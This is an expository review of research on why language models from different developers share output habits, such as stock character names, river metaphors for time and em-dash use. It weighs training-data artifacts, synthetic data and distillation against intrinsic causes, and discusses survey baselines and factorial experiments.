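# Telling shared training-data artifacts apart from intrinsic properties of language models

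## What it means for a shared habit to be an artifact or an intrinsic property

Chatbots from different developers write oddly similar stories. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of the stories, and the name Elias in 26.5%.

A large language model is a program that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and uses those probabilities to pick one. The probabilities result from training on text, and so do the model's *habits* (or tendencies), which are any measurable regularities in what it writes, such as a favoured word, a character's name, a theme or an opinion.

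Models from different developers share many habits, and it is often unclear why. The lighthouse stories might come from documents that every developer happens to have used, or something in the way all such models learn might push them toward one stock story, whatever text they are trained on. A developer can remove the documents if they are the cause, but if the training method is the cause, another stock story will replace the lighthouse. The cause also matters to anyone who treats agreement between models as evidence, since when two models learned an opinion from the same text, the second adds little evidence to the first.

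An *artifact* is a habit that would disappear or change if the developer changed particular training data or a particular reward. An *intrinsic property* is a habit that persists across a stated range of changes to the data because it follows from the training objective, the network's architecture or language itself.

### How a model is made, and where other models' text gets in

The first and largest stage is *pretraining*. The developer collects a very large body of text, has the network predict each next token, and adjusts its numerical parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting *base model* continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions, because the most likely continuation of a question on a web page may be another question.

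Developers turn a base model into an assistant by training it further. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model learns to imitate good answers to example instructions. In *preference training*, people or another model rate competing answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the higher-rated ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this by fitting a separate scoring model to the ratings, then training the language model to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the scoring model and trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Many developers add a round of reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check answers and reward correct ones. A model that has gone through some or all of this training is a *tuned model*, and models from one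 developer that share a training lineage form a *model family*.

*Synthetic data*, text that a language model wrote, can enter at each of these stages. Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, shows how extensively this can happen, because its makers publish all of its training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining mix of 5.9 trillion tokens, 76.1% of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The crawl runs to the end of 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared, so it must contain some chatbot text that people had posted online. The team also scored each page for quality with a classifier whose examples of good text included several collections of chatbot conversations. Pages with high scores could enter the mix up to seven times, which presumably favours pages that read like a chatbot's answer, whoever wrote them.

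A shorter "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens followed pretraining, and about 57% of those tokens came from sources that the team labels synthetic. The fine-tuning data for the version of Olmo 3 that reasons before it answers had about 2.3 million examples, many with answers by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, two models from Chinese developers. Training one model on another's outputs is called *distillation*. The preference pairs compared an answer from Qwen3 32B with one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, and in the last stage Qwen3 32B graded the open-ended chat. If an Olmo model and a Qwen model favour the same phrase, the first explanation to rule out is that Olmo learned it from Qwen.

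Other developers deliberately add large amounts of synthetic text to pretraining data. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes the usual method, in which a tuned model rephrases web pages, and a dataset of 486 billion tokens produced this way. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), a data firm generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Arcee's Trinity models, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web text. A base model trained on this much synthetic text is no longer a model of only what people wrote.

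### The candidate causes

Seven causes could put one habit into several models. The most benign is human language and culture. If people everywhere write about light and darkness, any good model of human writing will too. A second, narrower cause is common web text, because developers draw on much the same crawls, and the web over-represents some kinds of writing. A third is similar fine-tuning data and similar raters. Developers reuse public instruction sets, and raters may share tastes. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports earlier evidence that raters tend to prefer answers to which base models already assign high probability, even among equally correct answers. A fourth cause is text from other models, which can enter training data by any of the routes that Olmo 3 illustrates.

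The training objective (what training rewards) and the architecture (how the network is laid out) could produce a habit without any particular text being responsible. Chance could too. Every training run involves random choices, fixed by a number called the *seed*, and a habit may appear under one seed and not another. Chance alone is a poor explanation for a habit that many separately trained models share, but it can start one, because a quirk of a single run will spread if other developers train on that model's output. Someone who checks thousands of words for overlap will also find some by luck, so comparisons need a *null baseline*, the similarity one would measure if the effect in question were absent.

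The table gives what each cause predicts if it acts alone.

| Cause | Base models | Other developers' models | Other languages | Older models | Models trained on other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human language and culture | Present, at about the human rate | Present | Present where cultures agree | Present | Present if people wrote the text |
| Common web text | Present | Present if they use similar crawls | Weaker or different, since the pages differ | Present if the pages are old enough | Absent |
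| Similar fine-tuning data or raters | Absent or weak | Present where data or raters overlap | May carry over from English | Absent before such tuning began | Present after the same tuning |
| Text from other models | Present only if such text got into pretraining | Strongest among models with the same source | Depends on the language of the copied text | Absent before the source model existed | Absent if no model wrote or graded any of it |
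| Training objective | Present if next-token prediction is responsible, absent if preference training is | Present under the same objective | Present, perhaps with other content | Present under the same objective | Present, perhaps with other content |
| Architecture | Present | Present in similar networks | Present | Changes when the design changes | Present |
| Chance | Differs from seed to seed | No agreement beyond the null baseline | No firm prediction | No agreement beyond the null baseline | No agreement beyond the null baseline |

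The rows for human culture, web text and next-token prediction are nearly the same, because each would produce a habit that appears in base models and across all developers. A survey of current English-language chatbots therefore cannot tell these causes apart, however large it is. Comparison with human writing helps a little. If culture were the only cause, models would use a word about as often as people do, so an excess needs some other cause. The base-model column used to separate web text from fine-tuning quite well. With synthetic text making up over half of Olmo 3's midtraining, it now does so only for models whose training stopped before that stage or that predate it.

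The last column discriminates best but takes the most work to fill in. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, and a "modern twin" with the same architecture on web pages. They did this partly to learn how much of what people believe about language models concerns human language in general and how much concerns "this one dataset—the web—in particular", which is also the question behind the table. Their experience also shows how hard it is to change one cause while keeping the others out. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge the old-text model's answers when training it for conversation, and through this grader a smaller version picked up the modern web's habit of writing listicles, or numbered-list articles.

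### Intrinsic relative to what?

We can only call a habit intrinsic relative to a particular set of changes, because no habit survives every change of training data. The same network trained only on chess moves, for example, would have no favourite character name. Testing whether a habit survives particular changes follows what philosophers of science call an interventionist view of causes, in which X is a cause of Y if changing X, and leaving other things alone, would change Y.

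Put a little more exactly, let *h*(*D*, *T*) be the rate of a habit in a model with pretraining text *D* and tuning data *T*, averaged over several seeds, with architecture and objective fixed. Let *b* be the null baseline. Choose a range *R* of combinations of *D* and *T*, and a margin *m* that is large enough to care about. The habit persists across *R* if

*h*(*D*, *T*) ≥ *b* + *m* for every combination in *R*.

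If a shared habit persists when the training data is swapped among the datasets in *R*, and there is reason to think that the objective, the architecture or language itself causes it, the habit is intrinsic relative to *R*. The second condition matters because the datasets in *R* may share an ingredient that nobody varied. For example, a habit that persists across five web crawls from 2025 may come from the chatbot text in all five.

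The same habit can therefore be an artifact relative to one range of changes and intrinsic relative to another. For example, a habit of using numbered lists could persist through every change of web crawl but disappear when the judge changes. Two people may then agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the habit is intrinsic or an artifact, only because they have different changes in mind. This seems to account for a fair amount of the disagreement about such habits.

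Even with the range stated, a shared habit can come from both data and method, since a general mechanism can amplify a pattern that the data supplied. Suppose that pretraining leaves a model choosing the name Elias 55% of the time and Clara 45%, and that later training sharpens this preference, say by raising each probability to the tenth power and rescaling so that they sum to one. Elias now comes up 88% of the time. If the corpus had favoured Clara by the same margin, Clara would come up 88% of the time instead. The habit depends on the data to set the favourite and on the sharpening to make the preference strong enough to attract attention, so asking for their shares is a bit like asking how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about reasoning models, where the same later training can lead to different outcomes depending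 on what pretraining made available.

### The habit and its content

The Elias and Clara case contains two habits that are easy to confuse. The first is giving a single dominant answer where many would do, and the second is favoring that particular answer. They can have different causes, and evidence about one is often weak evidence about the other.

Models can share a strong tendency to repeat a few choices while differing in which choices they repeat. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when the prompt asks for a uniformly random choice, tuned models return the same option in more than 94% of calls, and traces this to the training that follows pretraining. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026), nearly every model had a favourite word, but most of these words differed. Every model used "light" in over 40% of its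 poems, while other favourites varied by model family, with "quiet" in 66% of the poems from OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and "world" in as many as 63% of those from Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Without a human baseline, even the shared use of "light" is weaker evidence of a model habit than it seems, since human poets are fond of the word too. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports a similar pattern in names, with Elara typical of Google's Gemma models and Elias of others.

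A controlled experiment separates habit from content more cleanly. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models from scratch on mathematical text together with up to three sets of worked solutions, each in its own recognisable format. GPT-3.5 had written one set as short programs, Mixtral-8x7B another as code, and Llama 3.1 405B the third as ordinary prose. They then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers regardless of format. Across the mixtures tested, the models quickly settled on one format and dropped the others.

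Within this range of data and model sizes, the models still converged on one format, but which format varied with the data mixture and the model's size. In one mixture, the Mixtral set appeared four times. The model began with 62% of its answers in the Mixtral format and 28% in the GPT-3.5 format, but switched to the GPT-3.5 format within one pass through the training questions. When the team doubled the Mixtral set, the starting proportions were much the same and the GPT-3.5 format was still more accurate, yet the model ended up in the Mixtral format. On a mixture of all three sets, a model with 150 million parameters settled on GPT-3.5-style programs, while a model with 1 billion settled on prose. The final format was also hard to predict from what the pretrained model wrote, which is a problem for anyone who studies outputs alone.

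It is uncertain how far this carries over to names and lighthouses, because the models were small and a story has no correct answer to reward. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always concentrate a model's answers on one format or method. Zhao and colleagues found that a stronger penalty for drifting from the pretrained model left some answers in a second format. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found a case where reinforcement learning preserved two methods. They taught a model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve invented arithmetic problems either forwards or backwards, choosing at random. Half the problems suited each method. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from about 80% (on somewhat easier problems) to at least 95%, mainly by matching each problem to the method that suited it. When 90% of the problems suited the forward method, about 90% of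 the solutions ran forwards. Models that had been taught only one method did not develop the other. Concentration may therefore happen separately for each type of prompt, to the extent that the reward distinguishes between types. A bare request for a story may provide no basis for such a distinction.

Not every model concentrates its outputs too much, either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports combinations of model and dataset where the outputs vary more than the target does. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) finds that the stage at which variety disappears depends on the fine-tuning data, and that examples from only one or two teacher models narrow the output early. The claim that models give one dominant answer therefore needs to specify the range of cases it covers.

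### A worked example with four models

The cleanest way to separate causes is to vary them together. Imagine two pretraining corpora, A and B, and two fine-tuning sets, X and Y. X contains plain instructions and answers, and Y adds preference pairs. Training every combination gives four models, and each writes 1,000 stories. The numbers below are invented. First, the share of stories whose hero has the name Elias:

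| | Fine-tuning set X | Fine-tuning set Y |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus A | 10% | 60% |
| Corpus B | 2% | 4% |

The *main effect* of the corpus is the average of row A minus the average of row B, or 35 − 3 = 32 percentage points. The main effect of the fine-tuning set is the average of column Y minus that of column X, or 32 − 6 = 26 points. The corpus has a somewhat larger effect on average, but the effect of each cause depends on the other. Moving from X to Y adds 50 points with corpus A and only 2 with corpus B. The difference between these two increases, 48 points, is the *interaction*, and it is larger than either main effect. Elias is common only when corpus A and set Y are combined. A researcher who had only the two models with corpus A would attribute the habit to the fine-tuning, and one who had only the two with set Y would attribute it to the corpus.

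We can measure the general habit in the same stories as the share that goes to the most frequent name, whatever it is. That name is Elias with corpus A and Clara with corpus B.

| | Fine-tuning set X | Fine-tuning set Y |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus A | 10% | 60% |
| Corpus B | 11% | 58% |

The main effect of the corpus has shrunk to half a point (35 against 34.5), while that of the fine-tuning set is 48.5 points (59 against 10.5). The interaction is 3 points, because the fine-tuning set's effect is 50 points with one corpus and 47 with the other. With 1,000 stories per model, its standard error is about 2.6 points, so it could easily be sampling noise. Having one dominant name is an artifact of fine-tuning set Y that persists when the corpora are swapped, but whether that name is *Elias* depends on both the corpus and the fine-tuning set.

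In a real grid, each cell should hold several training runs, because seeds add variation that extra stories cannot reveal. Whether there is an interaction also depends on the scale. If rates go from 10% to 20% in one row and from 2% to 4% in the other, there is an interaction in percentage points but not in ratios. Cost is the larger obstacle, since few groups can afford to pretrain a model twice for a comparison. Experimenters tend to swap finished base models instead. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) does this with two base models, two instruction sets and three seeds. The rows of such a grid can differ in architecture as well as in training text, and a main effect of the row does not show which of the two produced it.

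## Surveys of model outputs: do models really share a habit?

Before training a grid of models to explain a shared habit, researchers need to establish that the habit exists. Any two competent answers to the same request resemble each other because they share a language and subject and are often of similar length. A survey has to show that the models' answers are more alike than these factors would explain. It also has to distinguish repetition within one model from similarity between models, because only similarity between models can show a shared habit.

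### Ways of comparing texts

Most large surveys use *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, in such a way that texts about similar things get similar lists. If we treat two lists *x* and *y* as arrows from a common starting point, their *cosine similarity* is the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

cos(*x*, *y*) = (*x*₁*y*₁ + *x*₂*y*₂ + …) / (length of *x* × length of *y*)

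The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and about 0 when the texts are unrelated. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. A computer can calculate this for millions of pairs, but you can't tell from a single number what two texts have in common. Two metaphors, one comparing time to a river and the other comparing it to a thief, may score high because both are short, literary and about time.

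Measuring word overlap doesn't require an embedding model. One measure, the Jaccard index, is the number of distinct words (or short strings of letters) that two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either. "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" share three words out of five, so they score 0.6. The index misses similar ideas expressed in different words, so "Time is a river" and "Hours flow like water" score 0.

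A more direct method is to read the answers and label their content, for example by recording what each metaphor compares time to. The share of answers with the most common label is easy to interpret, but it depends on how fine the labels are, such as whether rivers and oceans get separate labels. Because reading thousands of answers is tedious, another language model usually does the labeling.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares automatic measures of similarity with human judgement. Eight people rated 90 pairs of chatbot answers for similarity of meaning and of form. Embedding similarity had a rank correlation of 0.417 with the ratings of meaning, where 1 would mean the same ordering of pairs. Matching the answers sentence by sentence raised the correlation to 0.606. Embedding similarity had almost no relation to the ratings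 of form (0.140), partly because the team had edited some pairs to change their form while keeping their meaning. But in a larger set of 500 pairs, it was also nearly unrelated to whether two answers were of similar length or both used lists.

### The Artificial Hivemind

The best-known survey is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The team chose 100 real user requests to GPT-4 that allow many good answers, such as writing a motto or a birthday joke. More than 70 models answered each request 50 times, and the main analysis covers 25 of those models. The team sampled each token from the model's own probabilities (a temperature of 1.0) after excluding the least likely tokens, which together hold a tenth of the probability (a top-p of 0.9).

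Individual models often gave similar answers to the same request, with an average similarity above 0.8 for 79% of model-request pairs. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with Alibaba's Qwen-Max and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. When asked to advertise a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two models gave the same motto word for word, but both were Qwen models, so this is weak evidence of agreement between developers.

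Rewording the requests made the answers only slightly less similar. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 paraphrase 30 of the requests, and 42 models answered both the originals and the paraphrases. The average similarity was 0.821 between answers to the same wording and 0.781 between answers to different wordings.

They write that "the exact causes remain unclear" because developers keep their training secret, and suggest shared data pipelines or contamination by synthetic data as possible causes.

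Their main example is a request for a metaphor about time. They plotted the embeddings of 1,250 answers in two dimensions and reported that the answers "form just two primary clusters", a large one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver.

### One river and no weaver

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) checked this example in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They collected 50 metaphors on each of 12 topics from 15 mostly newer models by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and obtained the original answers of 43 models from Jiang and colleagues. They then used Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, to record what each metaphor about time compared time to.

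A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 new answers and 90.2% of the 2,150 original ones. The weaver appeared in 13.6% of the new answers and 3.3% of the original ones, but the increase was mostly because some models offered several metaphors. Among the 617 new answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% chose the river and 3.9% the weaver. A separate run of Claude Fable 5, which could not see the first labels, checked 100 answers from each set. It agreed with the first labels on whether a river was present in all 100 answers from one set and 98 from the other.

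The two clusters were largely a product of the chart, because flattening the embeddings to two dimensions kept only about 18% of the variation among the original answers. The reanalysis strengthens the case that models share this particular habit, since models from many developers use one common metaphor rather than the two the first paper reported.

Time is an unusually favourable example, though. When Claude Fable 5 sorted a sample of the new metaphors by their central idea, the most common idea accounted for 68% of the answers about time and 72% of those about change. It accounted for only 23% for nature and about 24% for silence, food, hope and beauty.

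### Why the baseline decides the matter

A similarity of 0.8 can only be interpreted by comparing it with what unremarkable answers would score. Jiang and colleagues compared it with randomly paired answers, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Such pairs can be about unrelated subjects, such as an invented religion and the effects of doubling the oxygen in the air. Any writer who keeps to the subject, human or machine, will score above that baseline, so doing so is not evidence of a hivemind.

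Schaeffer and colleagues built a harder null baseline from pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. They used the original 43 models' answers and the original embedding model. To identify answers with different ideas, they had Claude Fable 5 label 100 answers to each of 15 prompts, and separately used a clustering program to group the embeddings for 50 prompts. The median similarity of different-idea pairs was 0.703 using the labels and 0.723 using the clusters, compared with about 0.11 for answers to different prompts.

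Most of the apparent convergence therefore comes from answering the same question. Of the different-idea pairs, 20% (by label) to 32% (by cluster) scored above 0.8, the threshold meant to indicate convergence. Jiang and colleagues reported 61.2% above 0.8 in a run with min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is about two to three times the rate for different-idea pairs, so some effect remains even against this baseline.

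The size of this remainder is uncertain. The 61.2% figure describes answers by one model at a time and appears to count whole sets of answers by their average similarity, while the different-idea pairs come from all 43 models together. Within the pooled answers, 28% to 44% of all same-prompt pairs are above 0.8, only about 1.4 times the different-idea rate. This ratio understates the difference, because "all pairs" includes the different-idea pairs. The baseline may also be too strict because it consists of models' answers. If all models share a style that makes even their different ideas sound alike, the baseline already includes part of the effect being measured. Schaeffer and colleagues found that style adds almost nothing to similarity when the topics differ, but only a comparison with human answers could show whether it adds to similarity when the topic is the same.

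Their labels also show that cosine similarity is poor at detecting a shared idea. For a typical prompt, a pair of answers that share an idea has about a 73% chance of scoring higher than a pair that don't, compared with 50% for guessing.

The same question about the baseline applies to another of the original results. Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 answers to a prompt from 25 models, picked the 50 that were most alike, and found that they came from about eight different models. If each model's answers were similar only to one another, all 50 would come from one model. If similarity didn't depend on which model wrote an answer, the 50 would be like a random draw from the pool. Each model would then have a probability of about 0.125 of being missing, so the expected number of models would be 25 × 0.875, or about 22. Eight is closer to one than to 22, but nobody knows what the number would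 be for 25 independent human writers.

Jiang and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but they had anticipated part of the criticism in their paper's limitations section. They grant that the division into river and weaver "may oversimplify the multidimensional nature of creative expression", and that embedding similarity may not capture the full range of creative variation.

### Compared with what people write

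People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that does it constantly may be reproducing a pattern in human writing. To find out, we need to know how often people make this comparison when given the same prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts from paid online workers, but dropped the attempt because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

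Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, avoided this by using OpenAssistant 2, an existing collection of conversations written by volunteers, which provided 390 prompts in 13 languages with about three human answers to each. They had 23 open-weight models from five families each answer every prompt 50 times, and compared the answers using the same embedding model as before. The table compares their averages with the figures from the other two surveys. Because the prompts differ between surveys, small differences between rows mean little.

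| Pair of answers | Cosine similarity | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | About 0.11 (median) | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same prompt, two people | 0.657 (mean) | Davey and colleagues |
| Same prompt, different ideas, written by models | 0.703 to 0.723 (median) | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same prompt, two different models | 0.750 (mean) | Davey and colleagues |
| Same prompt, two different models | 0.71 to 0.82 (means for pairs of models) | Jiang and colleagues |
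| Same prompt, one model twice | 0.857 (mean) | Davey and colleagues |

Two people who answer the same prompt score 0.657, which confirms that the prompt accounts for most of the similarity. Two different models are more alike than two people, by 0.093 on average. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 scored above the human figure. The other eight all included one of two very small models that often wrote gibberish in languages other than English.

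Different models' answers were more alike than different people's in 12 of the 13 languages. The exception was Basque, where people's answers were more alike. This may be because Basque was among the three languages into which the models translated worst, and incoherent answers score as diverse. The prompts also differed between languages, and the Basque ones may have left people less room to vary their answers. Even in Basque, a single model's repeated answers were more alike than different people's, though by the smallest margin of any language (0.076). Within a given language, this margin tended to be larger for the models that translated into it better, which fits the idea that weak command of a language hides a model's habit of giving similar answers. Averaged over all models, however, the margin was not larger in the languages they translated into better.

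Davey and colleagues checked their results with two other embedding models and with the overlap of four-character strings. On every measure, a single model's answers were more alike than people's in all 13 languages. Length might have explained this, because the models wrote about four times as much as the volunteers (2,337 characters against 585), and long answers have more room to cover the same ground. But when the team cut every answer to 500 characters, the gap in string overlap only fell from 0.141 to 0.138.

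They ran these checks only on the comparison of one model with itself. The finding that different models' answers are more alike than different people's matters more for shared habits, but it rests on a single embedding model and doesn't control for length. Volunteers built OpenAssistant to train chatbots, so some of the 23 models may have learned from these same prompts and answers. The result is good evidence that models' answers are unusually alike, but weaker evidence of how alike they are.

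### Alike in meaning, less alike in form

A high average similarity can also hide large differences. In *Same Lesson, Different Story*, Alshaalan, Albaker and colleagues (2026) had four models write one short story from each original proverb and another from its translation. The two stories usually had similar embeddings but often differed in who acted and who held power over whom.

To find out where models agree, Qiu and colleagues applied 25 measures to 18 models, with 30 answers from each model to each of 279 prompts. For every measure they took the average distance between two answers to the same prompt from the same model (*D*ₛ), between two answers to the same prompt from different models (*D*ₘ), and between randomly paired answers from the whole collection (*D*ᵣ). They then computed

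*N* = (*D*ᵣ − *D*ₘ) / (*D*ᵣ − *D*ₛ).

A value of 1 means that answers from two different models are as alike as two answers from one model, and a value of 0 means that they are no more alike than random answers. For embeddings, the value is (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101), or about 0.905.

| Measure | Same model | Different models | Random pairs | *N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
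| Use of bold or italics (markdown emphasis) | 0.073 | 0.235 | 0.327 | 0.364 |
| Shared word sequences (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Use of headers | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
| Stock openings | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |

So the models' answers are close in meaning but further apart in wording and layout. Stock openings show this most clearly. Each model opens its answers very consistently, but models hardly share these habits. When two models answer the same prompt, their openings differ almost as much as those of two answers picked at random.

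The comparison between rows is less reliable. The random pairs mostly answer different prompts, so their meanings are almost certain to be far apart, and any set of writers who stayed on topic would get a high *N* for embeddings. But two answers to different prompts may well use the same headers, so the prompt raises *N* less for the measures of layout. Part of the difference between 0.905 and 0.242 therefore reflects how strongly the prompt determines each feature.

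The embeddings of the answers also differ between models. In the metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected, two answers to the same prompt were on average 0.341 apart when drawn from the whole pool and 0.191 apart when drawn from the same model, where distance is one minus cosine similarity. The difference of 0.150, or 44% of the pool-wide average, is variety gained only by switching between models, and would be zero if the models were interchangeable.

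### What a sound survey would need

The most important thing missing from these surveys is a matched human sample, with people answering the same prompts at about the same length. It should include enough writers to measure how often the most common human answer comes up, and the organisers need a way to verify that people wrote the answers. Without such a sample, even identical answers from models are hard to interpret, because people also give the same answer to some prompts, such as completing the phrase "as busy as a".

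A survey also needs a null baseline for the same prompt, ideally built from human answers to avoid the problem of shared machine style. It needs several measures, because the river habit shows up best in labels, copied slogans show up best in word overlap, and formatting habits need another measure. Human raters should check at least a sample of the automatic scores.

Finally, researchers should fix the prompts, topics and sampling settings before they see any answers. Changing the topic alone moved the most common idea's share between 23% and 72%. Wording matters too, and more than the paraphrase test suggests. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to 34% of the answers that Claude Fable 5 could classify. However, more answers became unclassifiable, and the number of distinct ideas did not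 clearly rise. Sampling has had less attention. All of these surveys of open-ended prompts cut off the least likely tokens for most or all of their models, which removes some of the rarer answers and probably makes the models look more alike than they are.

Even a survey that met all these conditions could not identify a cause, because it does not vary the models' pretraining corpus, tuning or architecture. The similarity of 0.81 between DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o could arise because one learned from the other's output, because both learned from the same advertisements, or because the raters for both models liked the same kind of slogan.

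## Comparisons across developers and model versions

Comparing developers can narrow down the causes of a habit that only some models have. If only one developer's models favour a certain name, human culture and next-token prediction are poor explanations, because all developers' models share them. The most likely cause is something in that developer's own training, usually the tuning, since developers draw their pretraining text from much the same web crawls. If the next version uses the name less, something in the training probably changed between the two versions. When a habit appears in every model family, its cause is ambiguous, because nearly every candidate cause would produce it.

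A habit found in only one model family may still come from pretraining rather than tuning, because developers filter their pretraining text differently and add different synthetic data. Few developers publish enough for an outsider to tell whether a new version differs from the old one in its pretraining, its tuning or both.

### Default names for invented people

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, asked models to invent experts, such as a neuroscientist for a short story. They sent each version 30 requests for one expert, and sent many versions another 30 requests for two. Claude models most often used the name Elena Vasquez, often with Marcus Chen as a colleague. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only Google model tested, used Aris Thorne in 93% of its answers about one expert. The GPT models used their most common name, Elara Voss, less consistently. It peaked at 23% and was not regularly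 paired with another name.

The table follows the Claude names across nine versions, in order of release from May 2025 to spring 2026.

| Claude version | Vasquez, one expert requested | Vasquez, two requested | Chen, two requested | Both, two requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 66% | 60% | 30% | 23% |
| Opus 4 | 30% | 37% | 27% | 20% |
| Opus 4.1 | 16% | 23% | 20% | 13% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
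| Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 27% | 23% | 10% |
| Opus 4.5 | 30% | 13% | 10% | 3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 23% | 13% | 3% | 3% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 10% | 7% | 3% | 3% |

Brzozowski and Chung write that such pairs occur together far more often than expected by chance, but the excess for Claude is smaller than that suggests. If Sonnet 4 chose the two names independently, they would appear together in 18% of answers (60% of 30%), but they did so in 23%. Across all nine versions, the pair appeared in 26 answers, compared with about 13 expected from independent choices.

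In the Sonnet line, the name Vasquez fell from 20 answers in 30 to two, a drop far too large to be due to chance. The changes in the Opus line (nine answers, then five, nine, seven and three) could easily be chance. Brzozowski and Chung attribute the overall decline to deliberate suppression, but they infer this from the decline itself. New training data could have displaced the name without anyone at Anthropic intending it.

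Sonnet 4.5 never used the name Marcus Chen when asked for one expert, but it may still use the name outside these 30 requests. In an earlier test that Brzozowski and Chung cite, the same model gave that name to a software developer in all 100 attempts.

A model that stops using a favourite name can also adopt a new one. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* tested 20 model configurations with prompts that banned their 20 most frequent names. The top name's share of characters fell from 21% to 8% on average, but new favourites emerged. Google's Gemma 3 switched from Tiber to Hemlock, and Mistral's Ministral 3 from Elias to Veyra. Banning names in a prompt differs from training a model not to use them, but if Claude similarly switched to new favourites, the published rates would not show it because they track only a few names chosen in advance.

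In the same study, some names were specific to one family and others were shared. Without a ban, Tiber was the most common name in Gemma 3 and was not among the top three in any other family, which fits a cause specific to Google. But Elara was among the top three for models from Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Nvidia, and Elias was the most common name in both Ministral 3 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Brzozowski and Chung searched for full names, which makes families look more distinct than they are. "Elara Voss" counts as a GPT name even if many other developers' models also use "Elara". The surname isn't exclusive to GPT either, since Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 produced an Elian Voss and Gemini a Kaelen Voss when the researchers penalised repeated names.

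Real-life popularity doesn't explain the shared names. None of the five most frequent names in the English stories was among the 100 most common in the US birth records the study used. The remaining possible causes include fiction on the web, shared tuning data and copying between models, but comparing developers can't show which of them is responsible.

### Em dashes

Punctuation is easier to compare with human writing. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) had twelve models write 1,000-word essays on everyday topics and counted the em dashes, the long dashes that many readers take as a sign of AI writing. In a second round, Freeburg asked for flowing prose without *markdown*, which marks headings, lists and bold type with ordinary keyboard characters. The table gives em dashes per 1,000 words.

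| Model | Plain request | No markdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.29 | 1.31 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7.51 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 4.16 | 4.23 |
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 2.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.28 | 1.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.00 |

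Eight published human essays averaged 3.23 em dashes per 1,000 words, but they ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so even GPT-4.1 is within the human range. Meta's two Llama models wrote about 40,000 words without a single em dash, compared with about 130 expected at the average human rate, so not all language models use em dashes heavily. OpenAI's models alone range from 1.43 to 10.62, nearly the whole spread between developers, so the habit can't be a fixed trait of a model family either. There is also some evidence of deliberate adjustment, since Freeburg cites a public statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had changed how often ChatGPT used em dashes in response to what users liked.

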